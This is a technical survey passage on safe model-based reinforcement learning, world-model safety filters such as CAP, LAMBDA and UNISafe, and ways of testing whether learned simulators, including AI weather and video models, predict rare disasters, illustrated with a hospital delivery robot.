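Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called CAP, which adds a margin for model error to the predicted cost. The derivation follows MOPO's, with cost in place of reward. If u(s, a) is never smaller than the distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, then

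J_c(π) ≤ the expected discounted sum of c(s, a) + γβu(s, a) in the model,

where β is an upper limit on the cost that can still follow from any state. A policy that keeps the right-hand side within the budget is therefore within the budget in reality too.

When there are finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues can calculate a suitable u from n(s, a), the number of times the data contain each state and action:

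u(s, a) = √( |S| · ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8 · n(s, a)) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A slightly larger u covers every policy tried during training, not just the last one.

The proven margin is very wide. For a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves and δ = 0.05, it is 8.9/√n. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the formula provides no information about a move until the agent has tried it 80 times from the same square. Reducing u to 0.1 takes about 7,900 tries. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may have no solution with this margin.

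In practice, they replace the formula with κ/√n(s, a) and adjust κ after each round of training:

κ ← max(0, κ + η · (J_c(π) − b)),

where η is a learning rate and J_c(π) is the cost of running the policy in the real environment. If the real cost is over budget, the margin grows, and if it is under budget, the margin shrinks. In larger tasks, CAP estimates J_c from a single episode and uses either the ensemble's largest predicted standard deviation or its disagreement as u.

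This feedback works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a crash costs 1,000, a safe trip costs nothing, and the budget is 10. Each safe trip lowers κ by 10η and each crash raises it by 990η. These changes balance if the robot crashes on one trip in 100, which is the rate the budget allows. But a robot that crashes on 4% of trips, as on Route B, can easily complete 25 safe trips in a row, and each one makes it less cautious. Raising κ after a crash also has no effect where u is zero, so it can't make the robot avoid a hazard that all the models confidently miss.

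CAP does well where costs are frequent. Ma and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly generated grids of 64 squares, collecting 500 samples in each of 30 rounds. It never exceeded the safety limit and came close to the best possible return. Without the margin, the planner eventually found equally good policies but broke the limit most often along the way. Fixed values of κ led to violations and lower returns, because a value that suited one grid was too small or too large for another.

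The experiments also set a speed limit for the half-cheetah and a rule against skidding for a simulated racing car, which the planner observes from above. The table compares CAP with two methods that use no dynamics model. Each episode has 1,000 steps.

| Task and method | Training episodes | Final return | Final cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah (limit 152), CAP | 100 | 1,456 | 144 | 2% |
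| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 11% |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 20% |
| Car racing (limit 0), CAP | 200 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 47% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | −3.2 | 0.0 | 10% |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 58% |

On the half-cheetah, CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's return with a tenth of the experience and far fewer violations. On car racing, CAP had the fewest violations, with 93 in 200 episodes. Over the same number of episodes, PPO-Lagrangian had 101 and FOCOPS had 172. PPO-Lagrangian had no further violations in its remaining 800 episodes, which lowered its overall rate, but it never learned to drive. CAP still skidded in nearly half of its training episodes, and its final policy slightly exceeded the limit of zero.

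### LAMBDA: high estimates of both reward and cost

CAP adds its margin to the predictions of one fitted model or ensemble. LAMBDA, the algorithm that As and colleagues propose, compares several plausible models instead. It solves

maximise over π: the highest J(π) in any model, subject to the highest J_c(π) in any model being at most b.

The high reward estimate encourages the agent to try promising behaviour, and the high cost estimate keeps it away from behaviour that any model predicts to be dangerous. The two estimates may come from different models.

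LAMBDA fits an approximate probability distribution to the values the network's weights take during training, then draws five models from it. This takes less memory and computation than an ensemble. Suppose the five models predict harm scores of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 12 for a policy, and the safety limit is 10. A planner that averages the models accepts the policy, because the average score is 7.2. LAMBDA rejects it because one model predicts a score of 12.

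The method assumes that the true model is in the set of plausible models. Even if it is, the five sampled models can all have lower costs than the true model. If the true model were another random draw from the same distribution, its cost would exceed all five sampled costs one time in six. Reducing that to one time in 100 would take 99 samples.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without hitting other objects. The robots saw only small first-person camera images. LAMBDA was the only method tested that met the cost limit on all six tasks. It used one or two million steps, while the methods without a dynamics model used at least ten million. On three tasks, it earned as much reward as a version with no cost limit. But it failed to learn to push the box to its goal, which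 As and colleagues attribute to how little of the task the robot can see.

The limit was lenient, at an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. LAMBDA was also no safer than the earlier methods during training, since its average cost per training step was similar to theirs. As and colleagues leave open how to satisfy the limit throughout training. Each of their evaluations ran for ten episodes, enough to measure frequent collisions but not rare ones.

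### SafeDreamer, SPOWL and ActSafe

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes SafeDreamer (2023) as the state of the art on Safety Gym's image-based tasks, a status claimed for LAMBDA in 2022. SafeDreamer adds a cost limit to Dreamer. It trains a safe policy in the background and plans with a constrained version of the cross-entropy method, which CAP also uses. In each round, the planner simulates many action sequences. If enough of them stay within the predicted cost limit, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the lowest cost.

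Latyshev and colleagues object that this search treats the predicted costs as exact. Instead of using a fixed limit, their method, SPOWL, compares each new plan with a policy trained to keep costs near zero. It simulates several action sequences from that policy, averages their predicted reward and cost, and requires the plan to do at least as well on both. Before acting, SPOWL also compares the plan's first action with the policy's, using learned estimates of future reward and cost, and takes the policy's action unless the plan's is at least as good on both. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations on a range of control tasks.

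Comparing a plan's predicted cost with the policy's predicted cost cancels errors that affect all plans equally. If the model underestimates every cost by 5, a fixed limit allows plans that exceed it by up to 5, but the plan's ranking against the policy stays the same. Errors that differ between plans remain, so the search can still find a plan whose cost the model underestimates. The comparison also can't make the robot safer than its policy if the predicted improvements are false.

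ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of staying within the limit during learning, which LAMBDA left open. It explores where the model is uncertain, but only with policies that meet the limit under pessimistic predictions. Under certain assumptions, it is safe throughout training and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The assumptions include a safe policy to start from, dynamics and costs that change smoothly with the state and action, and calibrated uncertainty, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds with high probability.

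A hospital could meet the first requirement by starting with a slow, well-tested controller. Calibration is harder to achieve because the disagreement in Singh's ensemble was smaller than almost all of its errors, so bounds based on it would exclude the true value most of the time. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful at the top of the stairs, where moving one centimetre can change the outcome from a safe turn to a fall.

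### Blocking actions that lead to unavoidable failure

A safety filter checks the actions of an existing policy, or of a person with a remote control, and intervenes only when it predicts harm, so it doesn't require a new policy. In RCSP, a filter of this general kind prevented most of the failures.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that works inside a world model. They wanted to prevent failures that are easy to see but hard to define mathematically, such as a robot arm spilling sweets from an open bag. Once the spill is visible, it is too late to prevent, so the filter must recognise the earlier moment when the arm has pulled the bag too hard and a spill has become unavoidable.

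They first train a classifier on labelled images to give each internal state z of the world model a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. They then compute a value V for each state from

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] },

where z′ is the next state that the world model predicts. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it does its best to stay safe. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable.

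Suppose the robot is driving towards the stairs and needs more than one metre to stop. Each row of the table is one state.

| State | Margin now | Best value that can follow | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the landing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving, two metres from the step | 1 | 1, by braking | 1 |
| Moving, one metre from the step | 1 | −1, whatever it does | −1 |
| Falling | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At one metre, V is already negative although nothing has gone wrong yet, so the filter has to act at two metres. If the policy proposes to keep driving, the next state would have a negative V, and the filter replaces the action with the one that has the highest V, which is braking. A thousand safe steps can't compensate for one fall, because V measures the worst moment of a run instead of adding up penalties.

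A filter that uses the average E[V(z′)] can still allow an action that occasionally causes a fall. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of leading to a fall, with a value of −1, and a 96% chance of leading to a safe state, with a value of 1. The average is 0.92, so the filter allows the action. CVaR at α = 0.05 averages only the worst 5% of outcomes, which gives (−0.04 + 0.01)/0.05 = −0.6, so the filter would block it. Nakamura and colleagues mention CVaR and taking the worst of several samples as options, but their equation uses the average. CVaR would also make the filter block a harmless action if the model falsely predicted a 4% chance of a fall.

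The internal states have hundreds of dimensions, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V with reinforcement learning, using short rollouts that start from recorded observations. On a simulated car that had to avoid one obstacle, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect. In their simulations, it reduced a trained policy's failures by 63.6%. It also prevented failures while leaving fewer runs unfinished than methods based on penalties or cost budgets. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled the bag.

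The car's training data included many trips into the obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

### The car that teleports

A safety filter can miss a hazard that the training data leave out, as Seo and colleagues show with a simulated Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. The car must avoid a circular zone and a rectangular one, but the training data never show it entering the rectangle. When it steers in, the world model predicts that it has jumped back to safety, so the filter does not prevent it.

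The false prediction can also weaken protection against hazards that the model predicts correctly. V takes the maximum over actions, so a state counts as recoverable if even one action appears to lead to safety. Over 20 steps, the car has about 3.5 billion possible steering sequences, and the state will count as recoverable if the model wrongly predicts that just one of them reaches safety. If the car is about to hit the circle, the filter may calculate that the car can still escape through the rectangle, and so intervene too late. When it does intervene, its fallback action may take the car into the rectangle. The filter then exploits the model's error in the same way as a planner that maximizes reward.

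### UNISafe: treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Seo and colleagues presented a remedy called UNISafe at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning. It adds an uncertainty value u to the world model's internal state and counts high uncertainty as a failure. The new margin is

ℓ(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), w · (ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and w is a positive constant. The margin is negative if a failure is visible or if u exceeds ε. Here u is the Jensen-Rényi divergence for the transition into the state, computed from five or ten small networks that predict the next internal state.

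UNISafe then computes V from the new margin. A jump out of the rectangle with a high u counts as a failure, even if the car's predicted position looks safe. The filter also blocks earlier states from which the car can't avoid such a jump, because detecting only the jump itself might leave the car no time to turn away.

A low ε makes the filter block ordinary behaviour, while a high one lets hallucinations through. Seo and colleagues set it with conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from held-out data. For one of their tasks, the procedure is as follows:

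1. Set aside 100 recorded trajectories that the world model does not train on.
2. Compute u for every transition in each trajectory.
3. For each trajectory, find the value that 95% of its transitions stay below.
4. Sort the 100 values and use the 96th smallest as ε.

If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of its transitions will have u above ε. This holds for any distribution of u, even if u is a poor measure of uncertainty.

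### What the conformal threshold does not cover

The guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by mistaking familiar behaviour for unfamiliar behaviour, but not how often it accepts a dangerous action as familiar. It would therefore hold even if ε were so high that the filter never reacted to uncertainty.

Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 1,000 safe trips by the Dubins car, none of which entered the danger zones along two edges of the map. They then compared the filter's judgments with the true safe and unsafe states at three thresholds.

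| Threshold ε | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated value | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

The highest threshold raises fewer false alarms than the calibrated one, so it also satisfies the guarantee, but it misses 57% of the unsafe states. The calibrated threshold worked well here because u happened to separate familiar from unfamiliar transitions. If every network made the same confident mistake, u would be low and no useful threshold would detect the danger.

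Even the limit on false alarms holds only if new trajectories resemble the recorded ones, and a new policy, a new building or the filter's own interventions can change how the robot moves. The amount of calibration data also matters. In a test on a real robot, Seo and colleagues used only 30 trajectories and a 90% target. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 30 trajectories there is about a 15% chance that the true figure is below 85%.

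Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the learned value function, the fallback policy or the system as a whole. They also note that the model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and that the filter does not account for randomness in the environment.

### What the filter prevented

The benefit of treating unfamiliarity as failure depends on how many failures the data contain. Seo and colleagues trained filters on 1,000 expert trips, which never entered the danger zone, plus a varying number of random trips. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of safe states and the percentage of unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

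| Random trips added | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

The plain filter did no better than guessing when the data contained no failures. With 500 random trips, about 7% of the recorded states were failures, and the uncertainty term no longer improved accuracy. Rare disasters are closer to the case with no failures in the data.

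In block plucking, a harder test, a simulated robot arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block rests on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 successful and failed attempts, then ran a trained policy from 1,000 random starting positions with different filters.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
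| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, and its ten-point gap from the plain filter is too large to be chance, but one run in five still failed. The version in the last row uses a cruder measure that does not separate lack of data from randomness. Its failure rate was slightly lower, though that could be chance, and it left 28% of runs unfinished. It would look like the best filter if judged by failures alone, but it had the lowest success rate in the table.

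A plain filter can increase failures. When Seo and colleagues replaced the policy with one that imitates demonstrations, it failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with the plain filter. UNISafe reduced failures to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. In a harder version of the task, Seo and colleagues saw the plain filter intervene too late and then make abrupt movements that caused failures.

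Seo and colleagues also tested whether an uncertainty penalty during training could replace the filter. They trained a policy offline and subtracted half the Jensen-Rényi divergence from its reward at each step. The policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding the UNISafe filter lowered the failure rate to 26%, with 33% of runs unfinished. This supports using a filter as well as a penalty, but they report only one penalty weight, and experiments with the four-legged robot ANYmal D showed how much that choice can matter.

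In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without knocking the tower down, then place the block on top. The world model learned from 720 attempts, including 90 in which the tower fell. Seo and colleagues replayed the recorded commands from 50 attempts that had ended in collapse and let a filter correct them. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

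The difference is large, but the test is narrow. With 50 replays, UNISafe's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Every replay began with commands known to cause a collapse, so the test could not measure how often the filter blocks safe moves or whether the robot finishes its task. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could still tilt and pull blocks freely, but Seo and colleagues give no success rate for it. The tower was also arranged in nearly the same way each time.

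If even the fallback action has a u above ε, the filter stops the robot and waits for a person. The project page for *UNISafe* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a change in the blocks' colour. The filter keeps working if the world model can still predict reliably, and halts if the scene looks too different from the training data. Stopping is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but less useful for a car at speed or a hospital robot with one wheel already over the top step.

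### Guaranteeing that the filter recognises failures

Conformal prediction can also limit missed failures if labelled examples of failure are available. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in a filter that accepts a new safety rule after training. A user supplies an image of an outcome to avoid, such as objects in a part of the table that should stay clear, and the filter treats states that resemble the image closely enough as failures. Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold for resemblance using pairs of states that people have labelled as similar. If a new state is a failure of the kind in the image, the filter recognises it with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a chosen error rate.

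This guarantee covers recognising a failure in a given state, not predicting or avoiding one. Calibrating the learned value function directly would require knowing which states are truly unsafe, so Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to it and assume that its errors are small.

For rare disasters, the main obstacle is collecting enough labelled examples. A useful threshold with a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 independent examples, and a 99% guarantee requires 99. A robot that crashes on one trip in 10,000 would need about 190,000 trips to provide 19 crashes. Staged crashes could provide the examples sooner, but the guarantee would then apply only to crashes like the staged ones.

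## Testing whether the model's predictions of rare disasters can be trusted

Before the delivery robot drives through the hospital unsupervised, a reviewer has to accept or reject its planner. The reviewer can't base that decision on the planner's own risk scores, because they come from the dynamics model whose accuracy is in question. The evidence has to come from outside the model, mainly from real trips and records of past accidents. Real trips can rule out common disasters fairly quickly, but ruling out rare ones can take years, so the reviewer also needs tests designed to find the model's mistakes.

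### Why predictions of disasters are the least reliable

The training data usually contain few disasters or none, so the model has little to learn them from. Other problems remain even when the data do contain some:

- *Smoothing* pulls predictions towards common outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature will be 40 degrees with probability 10% and 30 degrees otherwise, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts 31 degrees and never 40. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that AI weather models tend to miss more extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead than a leading physics-based model does, largely for this reason.
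- A *missing mode* is a kind of outcome that the model never generates, like the fireballs that vanished from Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated Doom.
- *Errors over the horizon* can erase a hazard gradually. If the model loses an obstacle from 2% of the remaining rollouts at each step, only 36% of rollouts still contain it after 50 steps.
- *Changed conditions*, such as a new floor polish, can make a once accurate model wrong. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (2026) tested a learned ocean model on the climate of 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns but struggled with interactions deep in the ocean. Further training that lowered its squared error did not always improve its results in the changed climate.

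Running more rollouts solves none of these problems. Suppose the model gives a crash a probability of q when the true probability is p. If the planner estimates the crash rate from N independent rollouts, its expected squared error is

q(1 − q)/N + (q − p)².

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is model error, which doesn't depend on N. The table uses q = 1% and p = 4%.

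| Rollouts | Typical sampling error | Model error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 percentage point | 3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 3 points |

A million rollouts give a precise estimate of the planner's crash rate, 1.00%, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of four. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) drew 10,560 samples from a learned climate model to estimate the probability of very rare extremes of rain and heat. The large sample kept the statistical uncertainty small, but the paper warns that such a model may not generalise to conditions missing from its training data.

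### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting provides some of the best tests of learned simulators, because every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. AI weather models are trained on decades of reconstructed past weather. They predict several days ahead by repeatedly using their own output as the next input, as in a rollout.

To find out whether such a model can predict a disaster worse than any it has learned from, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained an AI weather model called FourCastNet on three main versions of the data from 1979 to 2015:

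- the full dataset;
- a version without the quarter of the data that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5;
- a control version of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones and lost other data at random.

They trained five models on each version, starting from different random parameters, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The models trained with strong cyclones predicted the storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storms would stop strengthening near the limit of the training data. When a forecast started from a storm already beyond that limit, these models predicted it would weaken.

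For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones missed the storm's true strength. Ensemble disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share, and Sun and colleagues note that nothing in the forecasts indicated they were wrong. Ordinary tests would also have missed the problem, because all three groups of models were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones.

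The models could, however, learn from strong cyclones in other regions. Models trained on data that lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and for three of 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their air pressure was just as low, because a different physical process drives them.

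*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The area around the city received an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the training data for that area never exceeded 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms with at least as much rain in other regions, and the study found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

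The cyclone experiment suggests that recorded falls on one hospital staircase could help a model predict falls on another, but recordings of small slips may not be enough. The experiment covers only one model and one type of disaster, so its results may not hold for others.

### Record heat and the choice of test

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several AI models on weather that nobody had removed from the data. They counted a record whenever the weather at a location exceeded every value for that month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

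Most of the AI models were more accurate on average than HRES, the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was more accurate at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were capped. The AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

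Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair because the AI models had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Wessel and colleagues instead compared *ensemble forecasts* of heat in 2022, each a set of 50 or more simulated outcomes. They included two newer AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction.

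| Forecast | Records hotter than every simulated outcome | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and they forecast close to the right number. The corrected physics-based ensemble also missed few records, but it forecast many that never happened. Judged only on misses, it would have looked as good as the AI models.

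This result counters much of the criticism of AI models on record heat, but not the findings of the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for London may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results, which cover one variable in one year, don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

The ranking also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 795,818 and 622,799 heat records, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models clearly did better when tested against the first, while the results against the second were mixed. They also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though they still missed about half of the heat records at those stations.

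A model can also predict a disaster's location well but its severity poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the spread of its forecasts was unreliable. A planner that minimises CVaR needs accurate predictions of severity as well as location.

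### Why a good forecaster can still be a bad basis for planning

A planner selects the cases its model has to predict, and it can select ones where the model is wrong. In weather forecasting, storms arise whether or not the model is wrong about them, so the test cases don't favour its mistakes.

Suppose a model predicts a 1% chance of a crash for each of 1,000 plans. Ten of the plans are shortcuts that always crash, and the other 990 never do. The model is perfectly *calibrated*, because 1% of the plans it rated at 1% do crash, so it would pass a calibration test on randomly chosen plans. But the shortcuts are the fastest plans, so the planner picks one and the robot crashes.

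The cyclone experiment applies more directly to planning, because a dynamics model that was never trained on severe crashes can fail to predict them whether or not a planner is searching it for plans that look safe. The good results on record heat are weaker evidence that a planner can rely on its model, because nobody was searching those models in this way.

Researchers sometimes search a weather model for particular outcomes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that made the simulated storm turn west and strike the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They propose using such storms for emergency planning.

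A reviewer could search a robot's dynamics model for disasters in the same way. The search can expose hazards that rarely appear in ordinary rollouts, but it can also turn up false alarms, because it looks for anything that makes the model predict a disaster. It also can't find hazards that the model is unable to generate.

### Video models that judge robot policies

When developers evaluate a robot policy in a video world model, the model generates the camera images that would follow the robot's actions, the policy responds to those images, and a person or another AI system judges whether the simulated robot succeeded. Developers then check whether the policies that do best in the simulation also do best in reality.

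Several models do very well by this standard. *RoboScape* (2025) reported a correlation of 0.953 between success rates in its model and in a conventional simulator, using saved versions of one type of policy on a single lifting task. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reported 0.983 for six policies on real robots, each tested in the same 90 situations.

These correlations show that a model can rank policies, but not that it predicts their failure rates correctly. Suppose three policies succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the model predicts 60%, 75% and 90%. The correlation is 1, even though each predicted failure rate is half the true one.

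*DreamTrue* (2026) found a bias of this kind in its baseline models. They showed the robot completing tasks after it had failed to grasp the object, and they overestimated success most for weak policies. A policy that never succeeds would have a predicted success rate of about 9%, according to the line fitted to their results. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and removed most of the upward bias, but an error of 7 points is still far too large for checking a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

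In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in seven video world models and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and compared the stage of the task at which each policy failed. They ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time to measure how much the results vary by chance.

| Compared with the first RoboTwin runs | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage |
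|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, second run | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Best world model for success rates | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The model that best predicted which policies would succeed was therefore almost useless for predicting where they would fail. Developers who relied on it might improve the robot's grip when the real problem was placing the object.

The benchmark's most useful test for a planner checks whether world models can predict when a small change turns success into failure. The researchers moved, rotated or resized one object until a policy's success rate in RoboTwin changed sharply, then reran both conditions with new random seeds. Across 60 such pairs, seven world models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, rotating a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced the actual success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change,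 and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

In LIBERO, another simulator, the models also failed to detect the changes, sometimes because they underestimated the policy's success. When a book's rotation changed from 40 to 50 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three of the models predicted 0% at both angles. Those models would have caught every failure, but they would also have rejected the 40-degree arrangement, where the policy always succeeded.

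Better training data can make a model's predictions of failure more accurate. *ProWorld* (2026) added simulated failures to its training data and reports that its model less often predicts a successful lift after a missed grasp. *PlayWorld* learned from a robot's undirected play, and the kinds of failure it predicted broadly matched the real ones. Both projects tested frequent failures, and no such comparison with real outcomes is possible for events as rare as Waymo's simulated encounter with an elephant.

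### How many real trips it takes

If the robot crashes on a fraction p of trips, independently each time, the probability of n safe trips in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p after n safe trips is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Crash rate to rule out | Safe trips needed | Time at 50 trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
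| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |

A single crash raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would need about 47,000 trips in total to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. A robot with a true crash rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 30,000 trips and failing the test.

The bound also assumes that the trials resemble future use. If floors are wet on 1% of trips, then 30,000 trips include only about 300 on wet floors, and the bound for wet floors is 1 in 100. Trips on the same quiet morning may not be independent, so they can provide less evidence than the same number of independent trips.

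### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a planner

Since the hospital can rarely collect 30,000 trips, the reviewer should combine real trials with tests that expose the model's errors more quickly.

1. **Fix the terms.** Freeze the planner and the model. Write down what counts as a dangerous event and which results would lead to rejection.
2. **Test the planner's own choices.** Let the planner choose routes in the real building while a supervisor stands ready to stop the robot. Before each trip, record the model's predicted probability of danger.
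3. **Compare tail costs.** Calculate CVaR from the model's predictions and again from the real trips.
4. **Replay known dangers.** Give the model the situations and actions that led to past disasters and near misses, and count how many it fails to predict. Include similar trips that ended safely.
5. **Check rejected options.** Take a random sample of the options that the planner avoided as too dangerous. Use a trusted simulator or expert review to count how many were harmless.
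6. **Repeat the tests** after every change to the planner or the model.

The second step matters most because recorded trips come from human drivers or older policies and may contain few of the states that the new planner seeks out. The winner's curse therefore hardly affects a test on held-out data. Supervision introduces a small bias of its own, since supervisors will stop some trips that would have ended safely, but counting each stop as a dangerous event is still better than counting it as a success.

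The replayed events must not come from the model's training data, or the test may measure only what the model memorized. The test also needs safe trips, because a test that uses only extreme events rewards a model for predicting extremes everywhere, a problem that Zhang, Fischer and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. The model from Xu and colleagues that rejected nearly every success would have passed a replay of failures alone.

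If the hospital has too few recorded accidents, it can create safer substitutes. *MiraBench* takes successful robot actions and changes them in six ways that should cause failure, including a weaker grip, an early release and a tilted wrist. The hospital could stage slips with a padded robot on a low step, or gradually move an obstacle to find the point where the robot starts to fail. Hansen and Wang's warning signals could help decide which plans to examine first, provided they pass a check like the one Wang proposes, which compares them with real outcomes.

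The trusted simulator in the fifth step should not share the dynamics model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator's value as evidence depends on whether it covers the relevant conditions and how independent it is of the system under test. A second neural network trained on the same recordings would be a poor choice. A physics simulator with measured friction and braking distances would be better, though it may still predict people's behavior incorrectly.

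A trusted simulator may be too slow to produce rare disasters by chance, but rare-event sampling can reduce the number of simulations needed. Suppose a fall requires four unlikely stages in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The fall then has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would usually contain none. With rare-event sampling, the reviewer runs 1,000 simulations of the first stage, keeps the 100 or so that move towards a fall, makes ten copies of each and repeats the process for the next stage. After four stages, about 100 simulations end in a fall, and the reviewer multiplies the fractions kept at each stage to estimate the fall's probability.

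*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this kind of method to a physics-based climate model and uses a learned model to help select which simulations to continue. Errors in the learned model can waste simulations, but the physics-based model still determines what happens in each one.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for the hospital robot. A dangerous event is a crash, a near miss or an emergency stop by the supervisor. In the first two rows, the predicted number is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities.

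| Test | Cases | Dangerous events predicted | Dangerous events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out recorded trips | 2,000 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Trips chosen by the planner | 600 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Replayed disasters and near misses | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Replayed safe trips | 40 | 6 | 0 |
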